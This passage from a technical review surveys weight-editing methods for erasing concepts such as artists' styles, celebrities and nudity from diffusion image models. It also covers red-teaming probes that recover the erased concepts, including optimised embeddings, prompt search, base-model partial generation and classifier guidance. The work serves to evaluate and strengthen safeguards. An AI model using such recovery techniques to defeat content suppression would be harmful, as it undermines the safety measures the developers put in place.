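Only candidates that move further than average stay on the list. For a single target, this means keeping the words that overlap most with it.

SPEED then adds variations of the remaining concepts. Random noise could produce meaningless embeddings that use up directions for no benefit, so SPEED adds noise only where the base matrix has little effect on the output. The edit must also leave the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt exactly unchanged, because every generation uses them.

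Li and colleagues tested these steps by erasing Van Gogh and measuring the average Fréchet distance for four other painters. The strict condition with a long list gave 50.4, worse than UCE's 44.5. The distance fell to 48.2 when they protected the start marker and empty prompt, to 38.0 when they filtered the list, and to 29.4 when they added the variations. So the choice of what to preserve contributed more than the strict condition. SPEED didn't always do the least harm. When they erased Picasso, it changed pictures in Monet's style slightly more than UCE did.

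SPEED scaled much better, however. After it erased 100 celebrities in five seconds, the detector recognised them in 5.9% of pictures and the celebrities who had not been erased in 85.5%. The figures for MACE were 4.8% and 80.2%, but it took about half an hour.

SPEED can also leave too much of the target behind. Its formula penalises the size of the edit, so when $c_\perp$ is short, the target doesn't move all the way to its anchor. This may explain a result from Sun and colleagues, who erased everyday classes one at a time. After SPEED, a classifier still recognised airplanes in 57.8% of pictures and birds in 38.5%, but cats in only 0.4%.

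### Rotating the weights

Sun and colleagues question whether edits should add to the weight matrix, as all of these do. Adding $\Delta W$ changes both the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment, they halved all the weights in $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the model drew much the same cat. A slight rotation shared by the whole layer changed the cat's appearance, and rotating each column separately spoiled the picture. They conclude that the columns' directions carry the meaning and that the angles between columns support picture quality. Their evidence is a handful of cat pictures, so the conclusion is better treated as a motivation than as a general finding.

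Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), multiplies each matrix by a rotation $R$. The basic version chooses $R$ to minimise

$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert RW_{\text{old}}c-W_{\text{old}}a\rVert^2+\sum_{p\in P}\lVert RW_{\text{old}}p-W_{\text{old}}p\rVert^2,\qquad R^\top R=I$$

These are UCE's two goals with a different kind of edit. The solution is also closed-form. The developer computes

$$M=\sum_{c\in E}(W_{\text{old}}a)(W_{\text{old}}c)^\top+\sum_{p\in P}(W_{\text{old}}p)(W_{\text{old}}p)^\top$$

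and decomposes it as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The best choice is then $R=UV^\top$.

In the two-dimensional example,

$$R\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.14&0.99\\0.99&0.14\end{pmatrix}$$

Strictly speaking, this is a reflection, which the formula also allows. It sends the target to $(-0.14,0.99)$, close to the anchor at $(0,1)$, and the preserved concept to $(0.71,0.71)$. Neither lands exactly where the developer wants it, because reflections, like rotations, can't change the angle between two vectors. The target is 53 degrees from the preserved concept, while the anchor is only 37 degrees from it. $R$ splits the 16-degree difference equally, so each concept lands 8 degrees from its intended position.

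Such conflicts become more common when a developer erases many concepts, so the full version of OCE doesn't assign each target an exact destination. Let $G$ be the projection onto the space spanned by all the targets' values and $G_*$ the projection onto the space spanned by the anchors' values. OCE replaces the first sum in $M$ with $-G(I-G_*)$, which discourages rotations that leave the targets at right angles to the anchors. To preserve the model's general abilities, it also adds overlaps averaged over every token in 30,000 COCO captions. The developer can compute this average once and reuse it for later edits.

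OCE erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. The table shows how often the detector recognised the erased celebrities and the others in two tests of this size.

| Method | Erased, Li et al. | Others, Li et al. | Erased, Sun et al. | Others, Sun et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.2% | 89.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 8.0% | 91.6% |
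| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| OCE | – | – | 3.4% | 94.4% |

Sun and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' setup, but their results for UCE are almost the opposite. In one test, UCE erased everyone and ruined the other faces, and in the other it did neither. The most likely reason is that UCE's settings balanced erasure and preservation differently, so a single row of results is weak evidence of what UCE can achieve. OCE's lead over SPEED is small, and the rotation alone doesn't account for it. With an exact destination for each target, OCE reached only 7.6% and 91.4%, slightly worse than SPEED on both measures. It overtook SPEED only when whole spaces replaced the individual destinations.

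OCE also did well on single objects. Across five everyday classes, recognition of the target averaged 4.6%, compared with 14.0% for UCE, and recognition of other classes was the same as in the base model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, without exact destinations, the substitute can end up between concepts. That matters mainly if the developer wants a particular replacement rather than any harmless picture.

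A rotation also loses no information, because the reverse rotation undoes it. OCE uses a different rotation for each matrix, so a single altered embedding generally can't reverse them all. But unlike the plain projection, OCE doesn't remove any direction.

### Separating a target from what it shares

Van Gogh's style shares features with other painters' styles, such as visible brushstrokes, so removing the whole direction for his style also weakens theirs. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents CARE, a method that tries to remove only what distinguishes the target. CARE changes the value vectors during generation rather than the weights, but its mathematics is relevant to weight editing because it offers a way to move between the plain projection and exact preservation.

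Let $t$ be the target's value vector, and let the rows of $B$ be the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep. CARE computes a new direction

$$d=\left(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

and removes that direction from each value vector $v$ in the prompt:

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d^\top v}{d^\top d}\,d$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that it shares with the kept concepts. The gate $\delta$ is close to zero when $v$ doesn't resemble the target, so unrelated words hardly change. When $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ points in the same direction as $t$, and CARE becomes a gated version of the plain projection.

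In the two-dimensional example, with $t=(1,0)$, one kept concept $(0.6,0.8)$ and the gate at one, the results are:

| $\gamma$ | Target becomes | Kept concept becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| 0.2 | (0.25, 0.43) | (0.49, 0.86) |
| Close to 0 | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.8) |

As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the edit preserves the kept concept but does not fully remove the target. What remains of the target is 0.6 times the kept concept, which is exactly the part the two share.

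Upman and colleagues compared CARE with AdaVD, an earlier method that removes the raw target direction. When they erased Bruce Lee, the CLIP score for his name fell from 30.8 in the base model to 20.7 with AdaVD and 18.4 with CARE. CARE also did less harm to pictures of Tom Cruise, with a Fréchet distance of 5.9 compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. When the target was Van Gogh, CARE did less harm than AdaVD to the styles of most other painters, though slightly more to Andy Warhol's. CARE was weaker at erasing several targets at once. When the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD.

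In practice, $\gamma$ can behave more like a switch than the continuous control it is described as. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, a value of 0.10 left the score at 30.0, so he was hardly erased, while 0.20 reduced it to 17.2. Keeping celebrities closely related to Bruce Lee gave worse erasure and worse preservation than keeping a set chosen without reference to him, presumably because protecting their faces also protected much of his.

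### Does entanglement set a limit?

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this trade-off when concepts overlap inside the model. They define a concept's region as the set of cross-attention activations, at one layer and one step, from prompts that produce the concept. They then widen each region by a margin and define the entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ as the share of the target concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they estimate $\kappa$ to be 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

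The argument assumes that generation is smooth: if an activation moves by a distance $x$, the probability that the picture shows a horse changes by at most $Lx$. Suppose a developer reduces that probability from one to at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt. Each activation in the horse region must then move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Wang and colleagues assume that prompts for other concepts move at least as far if their activations fall inside the overlap. Finally, they assume that at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts do fall inside it. It follows that the average movement for other concepts, $\gamma$ in their notation, satisfies

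$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. The algebra is correct, but the last assumption is implausible. $\kappa$ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover, not how many prompts for other concepts land there. Suppose a model can generate 1,000 other concepts, and seven of them, such as ponies and donkeys, cover 81% of the horse region. If prompts are spread evenly over the 1,000 concepts, those seven account for only 0.7% of the prompts.

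The measurements point to the same problem. If $L$ is 0.174, the steepest slope that Wang and colleagues observed, and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the minimum average movement for horses would be about 4.4. TRUST, a fine-tuning method, moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8 on average, but those for castles and cars by only 3.1. Most of what a model can draw is as unrelated to horses as castles are, so the average across everything it can draw would probably be below 4.4. The actual $L$ could be larger, which would lower the minimum and remove the contradiction, but then the theorem might guarantee very little damage.

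The overlap also doesn't prove that an edit must move the donkey's activation. The activations are averages over the image, taken from one layer. Two prompts can have similar averages there and still differ in ways that other parts of the network use. An edit might be able to separate "donkey" from "horse" by those differences. Even if the donkey's activation has to move, the donkey won't necessarily look any worse.

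Some neighbours can't be preserved because they belong to the concept being removed. Mares are horses, and they alone cover 78% of the horse region. Puppies and labradors are likewise dogs. Any method that prevents a model from generating horses for any prompt must also prevent it from generating mares. Donkeys are a better test of whether overlap makes damage unavoidable, because they cover 41% of the horse region but aren't horses.

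The experiments are more convincing than the proof, as a description of current methods. Wang and colleagues tested 13 of them on five targets. These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | Target absent when named | Neighbour preservation | Control preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
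| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |

No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbours. Methods exceeded both thresholds only for castles and snakes, the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$. STEREO, a fine-tuning method designed to resist attacks, erased almost everything but preserved only 18% of neighbours.

Damage tracks $\kappa$ less closely than the formula suggests. With ESD, activations for related prompts moved further as $\kappa$ rose, from 128 for castles to 235 for dogs. Yet ESD preserved 93.5% of the dog's neighbours and only 83.0% of the castle's, though it also erased dogs less thoroughly. Across five further targets and four methods, average neighbour preservation fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0% for snakes to 58.8% for cars. Estimates of $\kappa$ also depend on when it is measured. For castles, it was 0.77 at step 10 of 50 but 0.27 halfway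 through generation, although the ranking of concepts changed little.

A developer could still use $\kappa$ as a rough warning before editing, since it requires only the base model. But the experiments are limited evidence that nothing better is possible, because Wang and colleagues ran UCE without any preserved concepts and didn't test SPEED, double projections, OCE or CARE, all of which try to protect the neighbours that degraded most.

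## Editing other parts of the model

The closed-form edits described so far change how cross-attention turns a prompt's embeddings into keys and values. A developer could instead edit the text encoder that produces those embeddings, or the later layers that build the picture. The choice affects what else the edit damages and how easily a user can undo it.

### Editing the text encoder

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) changes a single matrix in CLIP's text encoder to update facts, such as who holds a public office. The paper doesn't test the method on erasure, but redirecting a painter's name to "art" would be the same kind of edit.

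Each layer of the encoder contains a small network with two matrices. ReFACT treats the second matrix, $W$, as a store of facts: given an internal vector $k$ for a subject, it returns a vector $v$ with information about that subject. To find the subject's vector $k^*$, ReFACT averages the vectors for its last token over several prompts. A short optimisation then searches for a new output $v^*$ that makes the encoding of the whole prompt resemble that of the replacement, and differ from those of the original and of unrelated prompts. Once $v^*$ is known, a formula gives the new matrix:

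$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. The added term is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one. $C$ records the overlaps among internal vectors from Wikipedia text and has the same role as $N$ in UCE. Because $C$ comes from general text, the developer doesn't have to list concepts to preserve.

ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters and takes up to two minutes. On TIME's test set, it succeeded on 88.0% of related prompts, compared with 64.1% for TIME. Of the prompts that an edit shouldn't affect, ReFACT left 79.2% unaffected, compared with 76.0% for TIME. Ninety edits in a row worked almost as well as single edits. An edit to "apple" also carried over to "Granny Smith", probably because the later layers of the encoder combine the new information with the rest of the phrase. ReFACT was less reliable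 on faces, where adding glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face, a problem TIME avoided.

He, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, made a much smaller change. The encoder first looks up a fixed vector for each token. Their method, EmbEdit, adjusts the vector for "bear" in small steps until the encoder's output for "bear" is close to its output for "polar bear". This requires optimisation, but only of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 2,048 in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

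The share of correct pictures for prompts that shouldn't change fell from 88.6% to 77.1%. A prompt without the edited token produces exactly the same picture as before, so the loss must come from prompts that share a token with the edited phrase. For example, when He and colleagues edited "ice cream" to mean strawberry ice cream, "a bucket of ice" also turned red.

EmbEdit still did better than TIME, which preserved 66.5%. It also kept working after 77 edits in a row, whereas the model edited with TIME produced noise. Orgad and colleagues had made 82 TIME edits in a single calculation without this problem, so it probably comes from applying the edits one after another.

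He et al. tested EmbEdit on default attributes and gender stereotypes. Its precision would be a drawback for erasure, because changing the vector for "Gogh" has no effect on a misspelling that splits into other tokens, or on a description of Van Gogh's brushwork.

### Why replacing the encoder undoes the edit

ReFACT and EmbEdit leave the denoising network unchanged, so it still produces Van Gogh's style when given the old embedding of "Van Gogh". If a user replaces the edited encoder with an unedited copy, the suppression disappears. Stable Diffusion's original encoder is easy to obtain because CompVis used CLIP's without changing it. Restoring the original vector for each edited token is enough to undo EmbEdit, which He and colleagues present as an advantage.

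An edit to cross-attention doesn't have this particular weakness. If a developer trains a new denoising network and publishes only the edited version, there is no public copy of the old weights to put back.

The separation between encoder and network can also help developers, since Kim and Qi point out that an edited CLIP encoder can suppress the same concepts in other models that use CLIP. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested this with HiRM, a method that changes only the CLIP encoder. Inserting the edited encoder into FLUX gave results competitive with methods that fine-tune FLUX itself, even though FLUX also uses a second, unedited encoder to process the prompt. Diff-Q, another method that edits the text encoder, had only a limited effect on FLUX.

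### Switching off individual weights

Changes to the layers that generate the image remain in place whichever encoder the user chooses. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) looks for weights to remove in the denoising network's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the image separately. Each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get hidden activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix, $W$.

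ConceptPrune runs the base model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". For each weight in $W$, it computes the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

where $H_j$ contains the activations of hidden unit $j$ across all the prompts and image positions. A weight qualifies for removal if it meets two conditions:

- With the target prompts, its score is in the top $k$ per cent of its row.
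- Its score is higher with the target prompts than with the reference prompts.

Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for both sets of prompts, the second condition amounts to hidden unit $j$ being more active when the prompt mentions Van Gogh. ConceptPrune zeroes every weight that qualifies at any of the early denoising steps, usually the first 10 of 50. These weights make up less than 3% of the matrices it searches and about 0.12% of the whole model.

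Across five painters, the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and prompts naming the painter fell from 42.1 to 26.9, while UCE reduced it to 32.8. Ordinary pictures degraded slightly more than with UCE, with a Fréchet distance of 16.9 compared with 15.7. On the ten-object test, recognition of the erased object fell to 1.8%, but erasing the English springer also removed a few related dog breeds.

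Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate each weight's contribution to a concept more directly. Let $J$ be the average squared difference between the noise that the network predicts with the target prompt and with an empty prompt. Their estimate of the effect of setting a weight $w_i$ to zero is

$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\;\approx\; w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

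If the right-hand side is positive, setting the weight to zero should bring the two predictions closer together, so the target prompt has less influence on the picture. One forward and one backward pass can score every weight. The erasure method, CAD-Erase, then zeroes the weights with the highest positive scores, which are 0.1% of the weights when erasing objects. It uses gradients but requires no training.

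Nguyen and colleagues repeated the object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Averaging their results over the ten classes gives:

| Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| CAD-Erase | 1.8% | 71.2% |

ConceptPrune did much worse here than in its original paper. Chavhan and colleagues used version 1.5 of the model, and Nguyen and colleagues had to guess one threshold missing from that paper. CAD-Erase removed slightly more than UCE, but recognition of other objects fell by seven percentage points. Neither pruning method has a term that protects listed concepts, and a weight set to zero no longer contributes to any picture.

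The results depend heavily on where in the model the edited weights are. When Nguyen and colleagues applied CAD-Erase to cross-attention instead of the feed-forward layers, recognition of the erased object fell only to 25.4%, and recognition of the other objects fell to 42.3%. Cross-attention seems to suit calculated edits much better than deletion.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a small number of weights hold the model's knowledge of a concept. Their results support a weaker claim, that changing a small number of weights is enough to disrupt it. They also found weights with negative scores, which work against the concept. Setting these to zero raised recognition of cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%. Doubling them reduced average recognition of objects to 3.5%, suppressing objects about as well as deleting the positive weights did, even though all the positive weights were still in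 place.

CAD-Erase took 66 seconds for both objects and painters. UCE took 9 seconds for objects but 386 for painters, where it had many other styles to preserve.

### Subtracting what fine-tuning adds

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, start by making the model better at the thing they want to suppress. They fine-tune a copy of the denoising network on pictures of the target concept, then subtract the resulting weight change from the base model:

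$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\tau$$

The difference $\tau$ is called a task vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Finding $\tau$ requires training, but producing the released model from it takes only arithmetic.

A first-order approximation gives a reason to expect this to work. Let $J(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to pictures of the target. For small $\alpha$,

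$$J(\theta_{\text{base}}-\alpha\tau)\approx J(\theta_{\text{base}})-\alpha\,\tau^\top\nabla J(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Fine-tuning moved the weights in a direction that raised $J$, so moving them in the opposite direction should lower it. This can also cause collateral damage. If training on Van Gogh's paintings also makes Monet's more likely, subtracting the task vector makes Monet's less likely. The approximation may also fail when $\alpha$ is large, and the calculation does not correct for this.

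Every picture used in the fine-tuning has an empty caption, so the training can't tie the change to the painter's name and should lower the probability of the style itself. In the terms used earlier, this is meant as removal, whereas an edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$ is meant as avoidance. In a toy model of handwritten digits, the chance of finding an input that produced the erased digit was also much lower after this kind of fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on prompts.

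Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. A value that blocks the prompt "Van Gogh" can still let other inputs produce his style, and a value high enough to block those may damage unrelated concepts. Pham, Marshall and colleagues therefore compute 100 artificial embeddings that all make the base model produce the target, some close to the embedding of its name and others far from it. They test different values of $\alpha$ on these embeddings while checking the model's pictures of six other concepts, including chain saws and Picasso's style.

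Leaving some blocks of the network unedited reduced the damage, but which blocks to leave depended on the target. Pham, Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to erase many concepts this way without seriously degrading the model.

### Models that mix text and image

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers. Text tokens and patches of the image pass through shared attention layers, in which both supply queries, keys and values. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, layer $l$ computes the key for "roses" from the same embedding $c$ at every step, whereas in the newer models the input changes:

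$$k^{(l)}=W_K^{(l)}c\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad k_t^{(l)}=W_K^{(l)}u_t^{(l)}$$

Here $u_t^{(l)}$ is the token's vector after the earlier layers have mixed in information from the unfinished image. It varies with the layer, the denoising step and the starting noise.

The closed-form recipe requires fixed vectors for the target and the anchor, which exist only before the mixing begins. One solution is to edit the network's input layers, as Zhang and colleagues did with double projections. Another is to work from activations, as CASE did in FLUX.1 [dev].

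FLUX's second text encoder, T5, also makes similarity a poor guide for choosing anchors or preserved concepts. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 other vocabulary entries, and the closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They therefore ask a language model for unrelated concepts.

Kumar and colleagues favour closed-form edits partly because they apply across architectures without retraining. Fan and colleagues, however, argue that methods built for cross-attention don't transfer directly to FLUX. They tested several on FLUX.1 [dev], erasing 100 artists' styles while trying to preserve another 100. The first two columns of the table give the CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' styles. The last column gives the Fréchet distance for ordinary captions, which is 21.3 for the base model.

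| Method | Erased styles (lower is better) | Preserved styles (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.3 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| ESD-x | 20.9 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 23.9 |
| EraseAnything++ | 20.7 | 27.3 | 21.5 |

UCE still affected the erased styles more than the preserved ones, but it made ordinary pictures much worse. ESD-x, which had barely changed other painters' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, now affected both groups about equally. But UCE did little harm to other objects when Zhang and colleagues used it on FLUX, so the damage probably depends on the settings and on which layers are edited. Least-squares edits like UCE can work on these models, but the older method has to be adapted.

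EraseAnything++ has the best balance in the table, but it trains a LoRA instead of making a closed-form edit. The training runs for 1,000 steps on matrices that process the text in the shared layers. It combines ESD's objective with a penalty on attention to the target word, and adjusts the balance at each step to limit harm to other concepts. Fan and colleagues also tried setting the attention to the target word to zero without training. This worked for "soccer" but failed for the misspelling "soccerrs".

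Deleting weights doesn't require a fixed embedding, so CAD-Erase carries over more easily to models without cross-attention. Nguyen and colleagues removed at most 0.03% of the parameters of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Detections of nudity fell 69%, from 514 to 157, compared with an 87% drop on Stable Diffusion XL, which has cross-attention. The CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 32.1 to 30.6.

None of these experiments used the larger FLUX.2 [dev], in which Black Forest Labs suppressed concepts by fine-tuning.

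## Testing whether the capability is still there

Before releasing an edited model, developers usually run it on ordinary prompts that name the target concept and use a classifier to count how many of the pictures still show it. They also check the model's pictures of other things, most often with the Fréchet inception distance and the CLIP score. A good result is evidence that the model suppresses the concept on prompts like those tested, but a model can pass even if it can still produce the concept from other prompts.

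### What the release test misses

Cho and colleagues call these scores reference-specific because they compare a model's output with a reference fixed in advance, such as a classifier's version of Van Gogh's style. A model can score well by avoiding that reference, whatever it draws instead. In their Van Gogh experiment, the classifier failed to recognise his style in 99% of a retain-only model's pictures, so the 100% for ESD couldn't show how much the two models differed. A worse score doesn't imply a much greater distance either. The classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 74% of pictures from a model edited with SalUn, another fine-tuning method, but that model's distance from a retain-only model was 217, close to ESD's 209.

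Cho and colleagues found a starker failure in a language model they had trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. On a standard benchmark, where zero is the best score, the model improved from −20.7 to −5.0, although it still gave some of the original answers word for word. The benchmark used paraphrases of the answers as its reference. With the original answers instead, the score was −31.1.

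General quality scores don't show whether an edited model still has a capability. When Sen Sharma and colleagues used the prompt "Nudity", the CLIP score was 22.99 for the base model and 22.96 after an edit with ESD-u. A score that barely changes when an edit suppresses what the prompt asks for can't reveal whether the model could still produce it in some other way.

### Seven methods and thirteen concepts

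Lu and colleagues looked for those other ways with several kinds of probe, generating more than 100,000 pictures. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, RECE, the two versions of ESD, task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. This soon damages everything else, so they stopped it after at most 60 steps.

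The thirteen concepts were ten objects, including churches, chain saws and French horns, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The accuracy figures below cover only the objects and show how often a classifier's first guess was the erased object. For the styles, Lu and colleagues used CLIP similarity.

Researchers first searched for unusual inputs that would bring the target back. Textual inversion, which people normally use to teach a model about their own possessions, learns an artificial token vector from 100 pictures of the target. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for changes to the prompt.

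Two further probes give the edited model visual context. In the inpainting probe, the edited model fills in a blank square that covers about a fifth of a picture of the target. In the partial-generation probe, the base model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest.

Another probe adds noise during generation. Each step of a common family of samplers has the form

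$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,c)+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the part that the network's prediction determines, $\epsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ is its usual size. With $\eta=0$, the starting noise determines the whole picture. With $\eta=1$, the sampler adds the usual amount of noise at each step. The probe raises $\eta$ above one, so the half-finished image can wander into regions that it would not otherwise reach.

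The final version of the study adds classifier guidance. A small classifier, trained to recognise the target in half-finished images, steers each denoising step towards images more likely to contain the target.

| Test (accuracy on the target, %) | UCE | RECE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vectors | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
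| Optimised embedding | 71.2 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Optimised prompt | 26.8 | 7.2 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Base model runs first 5 steps | 42.7 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Base model runs first 10 steps | 62.1 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Added noise | 21.9 | 13.0 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 45.6 | 33.3 | 47.8 | – | 30.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
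| Classifier guidance and noise | 75.6 | 36.7 | 73.3 | – | 35.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| *Accuracy on unrelated concepts* | 75.0 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

A developer who ran only the release test would probably choose UCE, which suppressed more than 95% of the targets and did the least harm to other concepts. But with an optimised embedding, the target came back in 71.2% of pictures. The algebra of UCE already implied that some embedding could undo the edit, but not that the text encoder could produce one. Because a learned token vector has to pass through that encoder, it appears that the encoder can produce such an embedding for most of these objects, although no real word corresponds to the vector.

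The prompt search succeeded against RECE in 7.2% of cases, far less often than against UCE. RECE was only slightly better than UCE when the base model started the picture, and an optimised embedding still worked against it in 58.2% of cases. This fits the earlier finding that RECE's extra targets all lie near one line in the embedding space.

No single probe would have been enough to assess every method. Task vectors resisted the optimised embedding and partial generation, but classifier guidance recovered the target in 30.2% of images. STEREO resisted almost every probe, but its accuracy rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the base model ran ten steps instead of five. ESD may have been weaker than usual here, because Lu and colleagues trained it for only 200 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original paper.

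The inpainting accuracies are nearly useless for comparing the methods. They all fall between 61.7% and 69.1%, not far below the base model's 77.7%, probably because the classifier could often recognise a church from the four-fifths of the picture still visible. The CLIP scores are more informative because they cover only the filled-in square. The base model scores 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7.

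Lu and colleagues also prompted models with the target's name while increasing the strength of the edit. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images shifted gradually towards one consistent substitute, while ESD's substitutes changed more abruptly and varied more. From these results and their other probes, they concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance rather than removal.

### Completing what the base model started

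*Unlearning or Concealment?*, by Sen Sharma and colleagues, had already combined partial generation with a theoretical argument in 2024. Methods such as ESD train the model to change its noise predictions when the prompt names the target. This objective doesn't require the model to forget how to complete a half-finished image in Van Gogh's style, so Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that such methods mainly conceal the target.

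The argument gives good reason to suspect that the capability remains, but an objective doesn't determine everything that training does to the weights. Changing the response to one prompt can also change layers that help to draw the concept. Gradient ascent is a counterexample, because it too only increases the error of noise predictions for the target and its prompts, yet most of Lu and colleagues' probes recovered very little from it. UCE is avoidance by design, so the conclusion holds for it without this argument.

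Sen Sharma and colleagues also prove that, for some ratio $\psi$ between zero and one, the edited model will recover the concept with high probability if the base model runs that share of the steps. This is almost certainly true when $\psi$ is close to one, so the result's significance depends on how small $\psi$ can be.

In the 100-step experiments, a prompt for *Starry Night* produced Van Gogh's style again at a ratio of 0.25, or 25 steps, after an edit with ESD-x. Dragons in the style of Greg Rutkowski returned at the same ratio after an edit with Ablating Concepts, a fine-tuning method that substitutes an anchor. After ESD-u, nudity returned at 0.089, or roughly nine steps. The results for Safe Self-Distillation, another fine-tuning method, are inconsistent. A figure caption describes nudity as successfully forgotten, but the text reports that it returned when the base model ran only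 one step. SafeGen, which edits self-attention, failed in some cases. None of these five methods was a closed-form edit.

To measure recovery, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the base model's pictures from the edited model's. The Concept Confidence Score (CCS) is the average probability that the partly generated pictures $p_i$ came from the base model. The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares each picture's features $f(p_i)$ with those of a picture $u_i$ from the edited model:

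$$\mathrm{CCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P(\text{base}\mid p_i),\qquad \mathrm{CRS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\big(\cos(f(p_i),f(u_i))\big)$$

If the edit has worked, the first score should be low and the second high. ESD-u scored 0.85 and 0.18 on nudity, and Ablating Concepts scored 0.98 and 0.04 on the robot R2-D2. Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that the edits concealed the concepts.

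The scores should be read with some caution. For concepts the model should forget, the paper's first formula uses $1-P(\text{base}\mid p_i)$, which would make a high score mean success, but the tables and discussion treat a high score as failure. The second score can't exceed 0.5, because the arctangent of one is $\pi/4$. The choice of classifier also makes a large difference. On "Bedroom", a prompt the edit should not have affected, three classifiers gave confidence scores of 0.41, 0.99 and 0.45.

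A more serious problem is that the scores average over ratios as high as 0.55, where even a model never trained on the target might produce it. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Stable Diffusion on a collection of flower pictures and another on the same collection without desert roses. The second copy completed the base model's unfinished desert roses only when the ratio reached about 0.55. Below that, it produced something more abstract.

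This is the paper's most useful experiment because all the others can be compared with it. Five or ten steps out of 50 correspond to ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, well below 0.55, so the unfinished images alone are unlikely to explain UCE's 42.7% and 62.1%. But one flower doesn't establish a general threshold. A painting style may become fixed earlier or later than a flower's shape, and Stable Diffusion may have learned something about desert roses in its original training.

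### Does recovery prove that the model kept the concept?

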